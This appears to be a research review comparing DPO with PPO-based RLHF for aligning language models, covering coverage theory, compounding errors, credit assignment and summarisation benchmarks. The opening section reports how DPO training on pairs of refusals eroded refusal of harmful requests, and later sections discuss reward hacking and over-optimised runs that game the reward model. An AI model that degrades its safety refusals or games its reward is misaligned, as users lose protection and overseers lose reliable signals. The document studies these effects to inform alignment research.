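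The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each harmful request in a set, marked refusals as better, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The refusal rate of a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models did about as badly on new requests. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most comparisons taught the model to prefer one refusal to another and moved probability away from refusals in general.

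These pairs were sampled from the model itself, following the standard recipe, so drawing comparisons from the reference policy doesn't prevent the problem. The experiments covered DPO and IPO but not PPO, and a reward model trained mostly on pairs of refusals might not have learned to reward refusal either. The paper also notes that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that the lost probability usually goes to acceptable responses.

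### Would RLHF avoid the unseen responses?

Xu, Fu and colleagues argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that RLHF is safer than DPO. According to their Theorem 4.1, every policy that RLHF can produce from a set of comparisons minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies that RLHF can't produce. DPO could therefore make every mistake that RLHF can, as well as others.

The first half of the theorem follows from the derivation of DPO, and the second half rests on an example with three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 50% each and the third a probability of zero. The data consist of one comparison, in which the first response beat the second. If the trained policy gives the first response probability a and the second probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), which reaches its minimum whenever b is zero. A policy that writes the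 first response 10% of the time and the third 90% therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its best policy multiplies each reference probability by some factor, so the third response's probability stays at zero.

The example depends entirely on that zero. DPO's derivation requires a reference policy that gives every response some probability. Language models meet this requirement because the function that turns their scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. Song and colleagues also object that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats.

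Both features are easy to change. Suppose the reference policy gives the third response a probability of 1% and the first two 49.5% each, people prefer the first response to the second 80% of the time, and β is 0.1. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the first response is about a million times as likely as the second, whatever the probability of the third. A policy with 10% on the first response, almost nothing on the second and 90% on the third is again a minimum.

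RLHF's reward model has to score the first response 1.39 higher than the second, and in the table their scores are 1.39 and 0. The comparisons don't determine its score for the third response either, and the best policy for RLHF depends on that score.

| Score of the unseen response | Its probability under RLHF's best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000002% |
| 0.69 | 0.002% |
| 1.39 | 2.0% |
| 2.00 | 90% |

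With a score of 2.00, RLHF produces the policy that it was supposed to be unable to produce. It can also produce every other policy that minimises the DPO loss and gives each response nonzero probability, because its reward model could have learned that policy's implicit reward instead. If both networks can represent anything, the two sets of policies are identical, so there is no strict separation between them.

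A low reference probability offers little protection. An unseen response that starts at a probability of 1% has to score 0.61 higher than the preferred one to reach 90%. If it starts at one in a million, it has to score 1.53 higher.

The first half of the theorem is also limited, because it assumes that the policy can be any distribution. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses and a policy with only one parameter. In that example, RLHF with a correct reward model reaches a policy that doesn't minimise the DPO loss on skewed data.

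In practice, the answer depends on whether a reward model scores unfamiliar responses sensibly, and whether it does so better than DPO's implicit reward. Xu and colleagues accept that a reward model may overrate such responses. In their simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. PPO still found the best policy, while DPO raised the probability of some missing responses from 0.11 to 0.23. Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's success to the KL penalty, which it applies to the responses that the policy writes. But with only eight possible responses, PPO can try each one many times, which is impossible with text. PPO also outperformed DPO in their tests with language models.

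### What coverage can guarantee

Song and colleagues prove a more careful version of the separation, based on how well the reference policy covers the responses that a trained policy might produce. Global coverage means that no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Local coverage requires this limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy.

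Their theorem shows that DPO needs global coverage, even if its implicit reward is almost exactly right for every response that the reference policy writes. Suppose the reference policy writes only two responses, and the implicit reward of each is 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, the trained policy then gives each response e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its correct probability. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the missing 9.5% can go to a response that the reference policy never writes, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite.

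RLHF needs only local coverage, as long as its reward model's scores are bounded. If they lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of RLHF's best policy can't exceed 2R/β. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF fails on the same kind of counterexample if the reward model can give the unseen response an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers routinely clip or rescale the scores during PPO training. DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit.

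This is an advantage of a separate reward model, but the guarantee is loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence can be as high as 20, so RLHF could in principle make a response e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as before. Song and colleagues point out that a bounded KL divergence doesn't rule out errors growing exponentially. DPO's guarantee is even looser. There are 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a reference probability of 10^−470 or less. C is therefore at least 10^470, which makes the bound useless in practice.

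### Penalising the policy's own samples

The theory suggests adding the part of RLHF that DPO lacks, a KL penalty calculated from fresh responses. Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which adds this penalty to the DPO loss. The policy must generate the responses during training, but they don't need labels, and HyPO uses neither a reward model nor a critic.

On summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one. Song and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations,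 its average score was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summarisation. Song and colleagues think this may be because a separate reward model generalises better.

Other researchers add a supervised term to the DPO loss that directly rewards the model for keeping good responses likely. In the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, this prevented the drop in refusals. Removing the comparisons whose two responses were most similar worked better, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more than 15% of the comparisons.

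### A stronger penalty than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak, for DPO and RLHF alike. It grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can make a rare response thousands of times more likely at little cost. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself:

χ² penalty = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses

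The chi-squared divergence between a policy and the reference policy, χ², also indicates how reliable the reward is on that policy's responses. If the reward is accurate on the reference policy's responses, its error on the other policy's responses is at most about √(1 + χ²) times as large. Penalising the divergence therefore steers the policy away from responses whose reward is uncertain.

The resulting method, χPO, differs from DPO in essentially one line of code. It replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is a response's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under DPO's KL penalty can make a response up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the reference model. Under χPO, the limit is on the order of 1 + 1/β, or 11.

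Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which a safe response has a reference probability of 50% and a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't given this information. All other responses have a reward of 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner may pick the wrong one as the best.

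For n = 100 and β = 0.1, this mistake leads to the following policies.

| Policy | Safe response | Bad rare response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO ends up worse than the reference policy and makes every response in the data less likely, including the preferred one. Increasing β to about 0.2 raises its expected reward to 0.42, close to the best it can do here. Huang and colleagues show that as n grows, DPO with the best possible β approaches the safe response's reward far more slowly than χPO does. They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't solve the problem.

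RLHF does no better than DPO in this example. Both fit the same mistaken reward, and with perfect optimisation under a KL penalty they produce the same policy. Song and colleagues require a limit on the reward, but that doesn't help here because the scores are already between 0 and 1. Replacing the KL penalty does help. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO and a version of RLHF with a chi-squared penalty both perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

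### Agreement between several policies

Those guarantees assume that the reference policy generated the responses in the data. In UltraFeedback, they come from many other models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for such data. It splits the comparisons into equal parts, trains a separate DPO policy on each with a slightly modified loss, and combines the policies when it generates text. Roughly, each response gets the lowest probability any policy assigns it, and these probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. A response that one policy overrates by accident gains little unless the others overrate it too.

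In their tests, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off during training when it used three policies for Llama-3.1-8B and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. Using more than two policies made the smaller models worse because each policy had fewer comparisons to learn from. The researchers also compared PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised term, measuring how often each model's responses beat those of the model before training.

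| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These figures come from the best point in each method's training, so they don't show whether performance fell afterwards. Barla and colleagues also prove that PEPO's training data needs to cover only the policy PEPO is compared with, and that the method doesn't need to know where the responses came from. But the proof treats every response as a separate case, and its error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so the bound is meaningless for all but very short text.

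PEPO is less simple than DPO. It runs several policies to generate each response, and training doesn't produce a single model that a developer could fine-tune further.

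## Do errors build up token by token, and does DPO reduce this?

Mistakes build up in long outputs, but there is little evidence that DPO reduces the problem, and the standard theory suggests that DPO is more exposed to it than PPO. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) call DPO promising for training agents because of its "alleviation of compounding errors", but they are comparing it with behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy an expert's actions, and not with RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to text.

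### Why one mistake can lead to many

The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving from an expert's example. The training data contain only the situations the expert got into. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the road has never seen how to steer back, so it is likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps.

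Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε in the situations the expert visits. Then

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound T²ε is 100. The learner can lose at most 1 per step, so the bound doesn't rule out failure at every step. If the first mistake spoils its own step and every later one, the expected loss is about 37 steps out of 100. The same learner would lose about 0.5 steps in a 10-step task, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about 70 times as large. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a milder example by Kääriäinen, whose formula gives about 29 mistakes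 in 100 steps.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. If ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches, and one mistake adds at most u to the cost of finishing the task when the expert takes over, then the extra cost is at most uTε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this bound is 1 if u is 1, and 5 if u is 5. But if even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

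### What this means for DPO and PPO

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. DPO trains on fixed responses, so the model is never trained to continue text it has just written. PPO trains the model on its own responses, including those with mistakes. On this argument, DPO is more exposed to compounding error because it lacks fresh samples, not because it lacks a separate reward model, and online DPO would share PPO's advantage.

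DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply to PPO, though, because no expert supplies the right next token. If the reward model wrongly scores responses containing the policy's own mistakes, PPO can update the policy in the wrong direction.

DPO's exposure to compounding error also depends on how far training moves the policy. *COBALT* (2026), which introduces a method for training coding models on stored partial conversations, proves that the method's disadvantage against online training is limited by how far the policy drifts from the model that wrote those conversations. By the same reasoning, DPO's training prefixes should still resemble the trained policy's own output if the reference policy wrote them and the trained policy stays close to it. The trained policy doesn't always stay close, as the large KL divergences in Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments show.

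A stronger objection is that DPO's loss compares whole responses, rather than training the model to imitate an expert token by token. The rejected responses may contain the mistakes that the model tends to make, so DPO can teach it to avoid errors that never appear in the demonstrations used for behaviour cloning.

Teaching a model to recover from errors is harder because the DPO loss gives the log-probability of every token in a response the same weight. If a rejected response contains an error followed by a correction, the loss pushes down the probability of both. Comparisons between two responses that share an error and differ in what follows would teach recovery more directly, but ordinary preference datasets aren't designed to supply them.

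### Does the loss really grow with the square of the length?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic result depends on how the learner is trained. Language models use the same weights at every step and minimise the log loss, which is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated text. If the expert also always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model class can represent it, the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the model class, but not directly on the sequence's length.

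If that chance is 5%, the expected loss is at most 5 steps out of 100, or 50 out of 1,000. The loss grows only linearly with the number of steps, even though the learner has never trained on its own mistakes. Foster and colleagues also prove that online imitation can't improve on this without further assumptions about the model class.

Two of the conditions are doubtful for text. There is rarely a single right next token, and Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth can return when the expert's choices are random, unless mistakes are recoverable. The model class may also be misspecified. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that the error of next-token prediction can then exceed that of the best available model by a factor that grows with sequence length. A more robust version limits this factor to roughly linear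 growth, but no next-token objective can do better than linear.

Approximation error and token-by-token error are therefore connected, because errors are more likely to grow when a model can't represent its target. But these theorems are about imitation, so they apply most directly to the supervised fine-tuning that comes before both DPO and RLHF. They don't establish how errors grow under the DPO loss.

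### Can a model recover from a mistake it has already written?

Swamy and colleagues question whether the usual argument for training a learner on its own mistakes applies to language models. The argument relies on the learner being able to recover, as a driver can steer back onto the road. A language model can't delete tokens it has already written, so if a one-sentence summary gives the wrong salary, nothing the model writes next will make it a good summary. In the bound, u may therefore be close to T, in which case PPO's fresh samples would bring no guaranteed advantage.

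This objection is weaker for models that reason at length before answering, because they can write that an earlier step was wrong and redo it. The mistaken tokens remain in the output, but they do little harm if only the final answer counts.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how earlier mistakes affect later steps. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. They then rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected.

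The error rate rises after a mistake, as the imitation argument predicts. Models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect. Swamy and colleagues note that developers train leading reasoning models with reinforcement learning on the models' own outputs, which fits the idea that such training teaches models to recover from mistakes. But Sinha and colleagues didn't compare training methods, and the extra computation of reasoning could also explain the difference.

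*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from reinforcement learning mainly to agents getting better at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than to consistently better individual steps. The trained agent's advantage over the base model can shrink or reverse when fewer interactions are allowed. If models can recover from errors and learn to do so from their own attempts, ordinary DPO is at a disadvantage on long tasks.

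### Can DPO tell which token was the mistake?

The best theoretical argument for DPO is that it can learn the value of each token from judgments of whole responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the DPO loss again, treating each token as a separate action. For the ideal policy π, they show that

β log( π(token | prefix) / π_ref(token | prefix) ) = r(token) + V(next prefix) − V(prefix)

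Here r(token) is any reward earned at that token, and V(prefix) is the value of continuing from that prefix with the ideal policy, after the KL penalty. V is zero once the response ends. Summing over the tokens of a response cancels every V except the prompt's, which is the same for both responses in a comparison and so cancels too, as Z(x) did in the original derivation. The loss doesn't change, but each token's share of the implicit reward is now its advantage, or how much the token improves or worsens the response's prospects.

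Take the earlier example of a weak opening that ends well 10% of the time and a strong one that ends well 50% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one. If the reference policy chooses each opening half the time and β is 1, the ideal policy gives these advantages:

| Opening | Advantage of the opening | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −0.26 | +0.84 | −0.16 |
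| Strong | +0.20 | +0.38 | −0.62 |

With either opening, the credits for the opening and ending add up to 0.58 if the ending is good and −0.42 if it is bad. A good ending after a weak opening gets the largest credit. So DPO can, in principle, learn to credit recovery from a weak opening even though people judge only complete responses.

In practice, a DPO model may divide the credit among tokens differently, because people's choices depend only on each response's total reward and, with limited data, the division depends on how the network generalises. PPO's critic has the same problem in another form. Rafailov and colleagues say that which approach works better "remains largely an open or empirical question".

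"From r to Q*" offers encouraging but slight evidence. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, then edited a summary about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The implicit reward changed mainly at the altered tokens, and it also marked the second error even though the first came before it. This was a qualitative check on a few examples with errors inserted by hand, so it doesn't show that the model makes fewer errors when it generates text.

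In the same paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested beam search, which keeps several partial responses and continues the most probable ones. This lets the system abandon a bad opening, which it can't do when the model writes a single response. Keeping five partial responses raised the win rate by 10–15% over the DPO model's normal output. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as a sign of over-optimisation. The token values were good enough to guide a limited search, but a wider search seems to have picked responses whose values were too high.

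### What happens as conversations and tasks get longer?

Direct measurements are scarce. The clearest test would be to train models with DPO and PPO on the same comparisons and count mistakes by their position in the response, but nobody seems to have published one.

The closest measurement covers turns of a conversation rather than individual tokens. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-it with several methods and had a larger Llama model play the user. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the starting model's in 500 test conversations. The table gives the win rates for three versions of DPO and for REFUEL, the researchers' own method, which trains on the model's own conversations and accounts for how each one ends.

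| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, stored history and responses | 51.2% | 46.8% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 46.8% |
| DPO, stored history, fresh responses | 56.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% | 50.6% | 48.8% |
| DPO, fresh history and responses | 56.8% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

The second and third versions of DPO differ only in whether the earlier turns came from a dataset or from the model's own conversations. Using the model's own conversations raised the win rate by 0.6 points at turn 1 and 3.6 points at turn 5. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so this result alone is weak evidence. But the same change to REBEL, a related method, lowered its win rate by 4.8 points at turn 1 and raised it by 9.4 points at turn 5. For both methods, the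 change helped more at turn 5 than at turn 1, as the imitation argument predicts.

Every method got its labels or scores from the same reward model, so using a reward model can't explain these differences. Reinforcement learning didn't guarantee better results either, since RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic, averaged 48.0% with fresh histories, compared with 53.7% for DPO. Gao, Zhan and colleagues left out PPO because of the compute it requires.

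The best evidence on response length is an experiment by Swamy and colleagues with two-word summaries. On summaries of normal length, online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, beat ordinary DPO by roughly 10 to 12 points. On two-word summaries, where errors have almost no room to build up, it led by about one point at most. Swamy and colleagues offer another explanation, that writing a two-word summary is no harder than judging one. In support, they found that fresh samples also brought no improvement on full-length summaries when the reward was word overlap with a reference summary. Length alone therefore doesn't explain when fresh samples help. Swamy and colleagues predict a larger gap on tasks with many turns, but didn't test this.

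Results from agents are mixed. On ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments, Shi, Yuan and colleagues report that PPO scored 0.594 on familiar kinds of task and 0.517 on new ones. ETO, which applies the DPO loss to the agent's fresh attempts, scored 0.685 and 0.611. So PPO doesn't always do better on long tasks, although ETO has the fresh samples that ordinary DPO lacks. In a separate test, Shi, Yuan and colleagues found that DPO's performance fell rapidly as the faulty attempts used as rejected examples got longer. That test varied the length of the training data, so it doesn't show how errors build up during a task.

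*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) reports that both ordinary and iterative DPO fall well short of PPO on hard programming problems. It concludes that fixed training data can't be the only reason for DPO's weaker results.

*DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025) found that DPO brought only modest gains when agents could take up to 50 steps, and suggested accumulating errors as one explanation, but hardware failures interrupted some of those runs. In *Multi²* (2026), online reinforcement learning improved an agent that had first trained offline, with larger gains on unfamiliar tasks. The paper attributes the gains to fewer compounding errors, but on familiar tasks the agent improved only on the easy and medium ones and performed about the same on the hard ones.

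## What did comparisons on summarisation find?

DPO narrowly beat PPO on summarisation in the paper that introduced DPO, but in most later studies PPO did as well or better. Most of this work uses the same Reddit posts as the over-optimisation tests of DPO. The dataset, TL;DR, contains about 117,000 posts with human-written summaries and about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries. Win rates again show how often a language model rates the trained model's summary above the human one.

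### The 2023 results

Rafailov and colleagues started from a version of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human summaries. They trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO, then used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with human ones. The DPO model's summaries won about 61% of the time and the PPO model's 57%.

Both figures are for a temperature of 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0 it always picks the most probable next token, and at 1 it samples tokens with the probabilities it has learned. PPO did best at 0, and its win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model at high temperatures, while DPO's was much steadier. This matters because the two methods share an objective that concerns responses sampled at temperature 1, where DPO's lead in this experiment was larger than four points.

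Rafailov and colleagues also tested both models on news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, without further training. At temperature 0, DPO beat the human summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%. At 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. Both models usually lost to the human summaries, but DPO's lead over PPO was about twice as large as on Reddit posts. PPO still did worse on news even though it had trained on more Reddit posts than DPO, because it can use posts without human comparisons.

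### What human judges preferred

To check GPT-4's verdicts, the researchers recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background. The volunteers compared DPO's summaries at temperature 0.25 with PPO's at temperature 0, and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgments.

The 58% preference for DPO's summaries comes from 272 judgments of only 150 pairs of summaries, nearly all of which had two raters. The two raters agreed 65% of the time, compared with the 51% expected by chance, so their judgments were not fully independent. Allowing for this leaves the equivalent of about 210 independent judgments and a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 65%. If all the judgments had been independent, the standard error would have been √(0.58 × 0.42 / 272), or 3.0 percentage points, and the interval would have been 52% to 64%. People probably preferred DPO's summaries, but the true preference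 could be anything from negligible to almost two to one.

GPT-4 judged the same comparison with two different prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points. The concise prompt also told GPT-4 to penalise irrelevant details and said that a good summary is precise and concise. DPO won 47% of the time with the simple prompt and 54% with the concise one, so which method came out ahead depended on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because, with the simple one, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

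Two more comparisons set PPO at temperature 0 against PPO at temperature 1 and against the fine-tuned model from which training started.

| Opponent of PPO at temperature 0 | Wins according to people | GPT-4, concise prompt | GPT-4, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned model, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

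In all three comparisons and with both prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO at temperature 0 more often than people did. The difference was largest in the comparison with the fine-tuned model, which people chose 43% of the time and GPT-4 chose at most 32% of the time. The samples are small, but they suggest that GPT-4 overrated PPO's summaries.

The researchers considered GPT-4 a reasonable substitute for human judges because it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. When the comparison was between DPO and PPO, both rates were only about two in three. With so much disagreement, a judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still consistently favour one method.

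GPT-4's judgments were at least consistent with each other. Against the same human summaries, DPO won 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates imply that DPO should win 54% of direct comparisons with PPO. It did win 54% when GPT-4 judged them with the concise prompt.

### A test with a known reward

In the summarisation tests, PPO's lower win rate could have come from the reward model or from PPO itself. The same paper's test on film reviews separates the two. The model received the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it positively. A sentiment classifier defined the true reward, so the researchers could measure each method's performance exactly.

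The researchers used GPT-2-large as the policy and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier labelled every pair of continuations for each opening, giving 150,000 comparisons. DPO trained on these labels. One version of PPO used a reward model trained on them, and another used the classifier's own scores. Across 22 runs covering all the methods, the researchers varied the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and plotted the average true reward against the KL divergence. DPO got a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It also beat the version of PPO that used the classifier's scores, even after the researchers tuned that version further and normalised its rewards.

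PPO with the true reward has no reward model, so it has no reward-model error. It also had more information than DPO, which learned only which of two continuations scored higher. If training had been perfect, DPO could not have beaten it, because the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty has, by definition, the highest reward the network can achieve at that divergence or less. DPO's lead over this version of PPO must therefore be due to PPO's optimisation error.

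### Was the reward model too weak?

Shi and colleagues blame DPO's lead on a weak reward model from the film-review test. That model and the policy both started from GPT-2-large, so the reward model was no smaller. Its errors can explain at most the gap between PPO with the learned reward and PPO with the true reward.

Shi and colleagues' explanation is more plausible for summarisation, where nobody knows the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues also tested best-of-N, which relies on a learned reward model but avoids PPO's optimisation problems. DPO's highest win rate exceeded that of best-of-N, which stopped improving after roughly 64 to 128 samples. The reward model may have failed to score better summaries higher, as Shi and colleagues' explanation implies. But the fine-tuned model may also have produced few summaries better than those already picked.

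### Later comparisons

Later researchers put more work into the reinforcement learning side. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced OpenAI's earlier TL;DR work and documented more than 20 implementation details. For example, they started the critic from the reward model's weights and gave a fixed low score to any summary that didn't end within the length limit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, with four random seeds each. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human summaries nearly 80% of the time, according to GPT-3.5.

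The smallest models were less reliable. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs reached high KL divergences, of about 50 and 85, and won less than 20% of the time, although they scored higher on the RLHF objective than the other runs. Their summaries ran words together without spaces. This is a clear case of error amplification. The reward model of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the two larger reward models agreed on 73% and 77%.

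Huang and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with their reward models, using the same data in the same order. The implicit reward was less accurate on new comparisons at all three model sizes and with all four seeds, but they didn't measure DPO's win rate. They suspect that DPO's optimisation problem is harder, because a reward model can change its score through its last layer alone, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

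*Back to Basics* (2024) compared DPO and PPO with simpler reinforcement learning methods, including RLOO, which samples several summaries of each post and compares each one's score with the average of the others. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces another such method, used Huang and colleagues' code for both DPO and PPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) also reports DPO and PPO as baselines for a new method.

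The table shows win rates against the human summaries. "Before" is the win rate of the fine-tuned model that training started from, where the study reports it.

| Study | Model | Judge | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-J, 6B | GPT-4 | – | 61% | 57% |
| *Back to Basics* | Pythia, 6.9B | GPT-4 | – | 66.6% | 67.6% |
| *REBEL* | Pythia, 1.4B | GPT-4 | 24.9% | 42.7% | 51.7% |
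| *REBEL* | Pythia, 2.8B | GPT-4 | 28.2% | 53.7% | 67.4% |
| *REBEL* | Pythia, 6.9B | GPT-4 (GPT-3.5 for PPO) | 45.2% | 68.4% | 77.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9B | GPT-3.5 | – | – | nearly 80% |
| *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* | Pythia, 2.8B | GPT-4 | 48.5% | 61.2% | 57.3% |

Two rows are weaker evidence than the others. *REBEL* took its PPO figure for the largest model from Huang and colleagues, so that figure comes from a different judge. The figures in the last row are within half a point of those from 2023, which is surprising for a different base model, so counting them as an independent replication would be unwise.

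*MA-RLHF* (2024) tested another family of models and found that DPO did no better than PPO with Gemma-2B on TL;DR, when scored by either the reward model or GPT-4.

### How much depends on tuning?

*Back to Basics* gives the clearest measure of how much the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm matters, because every such algorithm in the study used the same reward model. PPO won 67.6% of the time, and RLOO, with four summaries per post, won 77.9%. The reward model was therefore good enough for a win rate of at least 77.9%, and most of PPO's shortfall was due to optimisation. RLOO also beat DPO by 11 points, so the reward model's errors can't have done more harm than whatever limited DPO.

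Good results are possible with a small reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy against a 1-billion-parameter reward model. An ordinary reinforcement learning method raised the win rate from 46.4% to 87.3%. However, this was a single run, and the judge was the same model whose preferences the training was meant to satisfy.

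DPO's settings may also have hurt its results. Rafailov and colleagues said they hadn't meaningfully tuned their β of 0.5. *REBEL* used 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues had chosen to match PPO's penalty. In practice, the same β doesn't keep both methods equally close to the reference policy. For the models with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO's KL divergence was 64.3 and PPO's was 27.2. DPO tends to get worse when it drifts that far, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the 14-point gap. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also found that DPO moved much further from the reference policy than a method that applies the penalty to fresh samples.

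Drift can't explain all of PPO's lead, because at 1.4 billion parameters the two methods had almost the same divergence (29.6 for DPO and 29.3 for PPO) and PPO still led by nine points.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that DPO got worse on TL;DR with longer training, so it reports DPO after 100,000 samples and PPO after 300,000. *REBEL* trained DPO for a single pass through about 93,000 comparisons, so training for too long probably doesn't explain its low DPO results.

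DPO's win rate varies widely between studies, even with the same base model and GPT-4 as the judge. With Pythia 2.8B, it was 44.4% in Song and colleagues' experiments, 53.7% in *REBEL* and 61.2% in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*. This 17-point spread is larger than the gap between DPO and PPO in any row of the table. Differences in the starting models may explain part of it, since the win rate before preference training was 28.2% in the second study and 48.5% in the third.

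### How much depends on the judge?

Longer summaries tend to win comparisons. Huang and colleagues found that PPO's win rate rose with the length of its summaries, and that PPO wrote longer ones than the fine-tuned model did. PPO still beat the fine-tuned model on summaries of similar relative length, so length wasn't the only reason it won. They didn't run the same check for DPO. The human summaries in TL;DR are often terse, and in an example from *REBEL*, GPT-4 rejected one as "too brief and rather disjointed".

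Later prompts may also have favoured PPO. Those in *REBEL* and in Huang and colleagues' study ask for accuracy, coverage and coherence. Like the concise prompt from 2023, they tell the judge to penalise irrelevant details, but they don't say that a good summary is concise. In 2023, removing both instructions moved the result seven points towards PPO. Removing only one might have a smaller effect in the same direction, but hardly enough to explain leads of 9 and 14 points.

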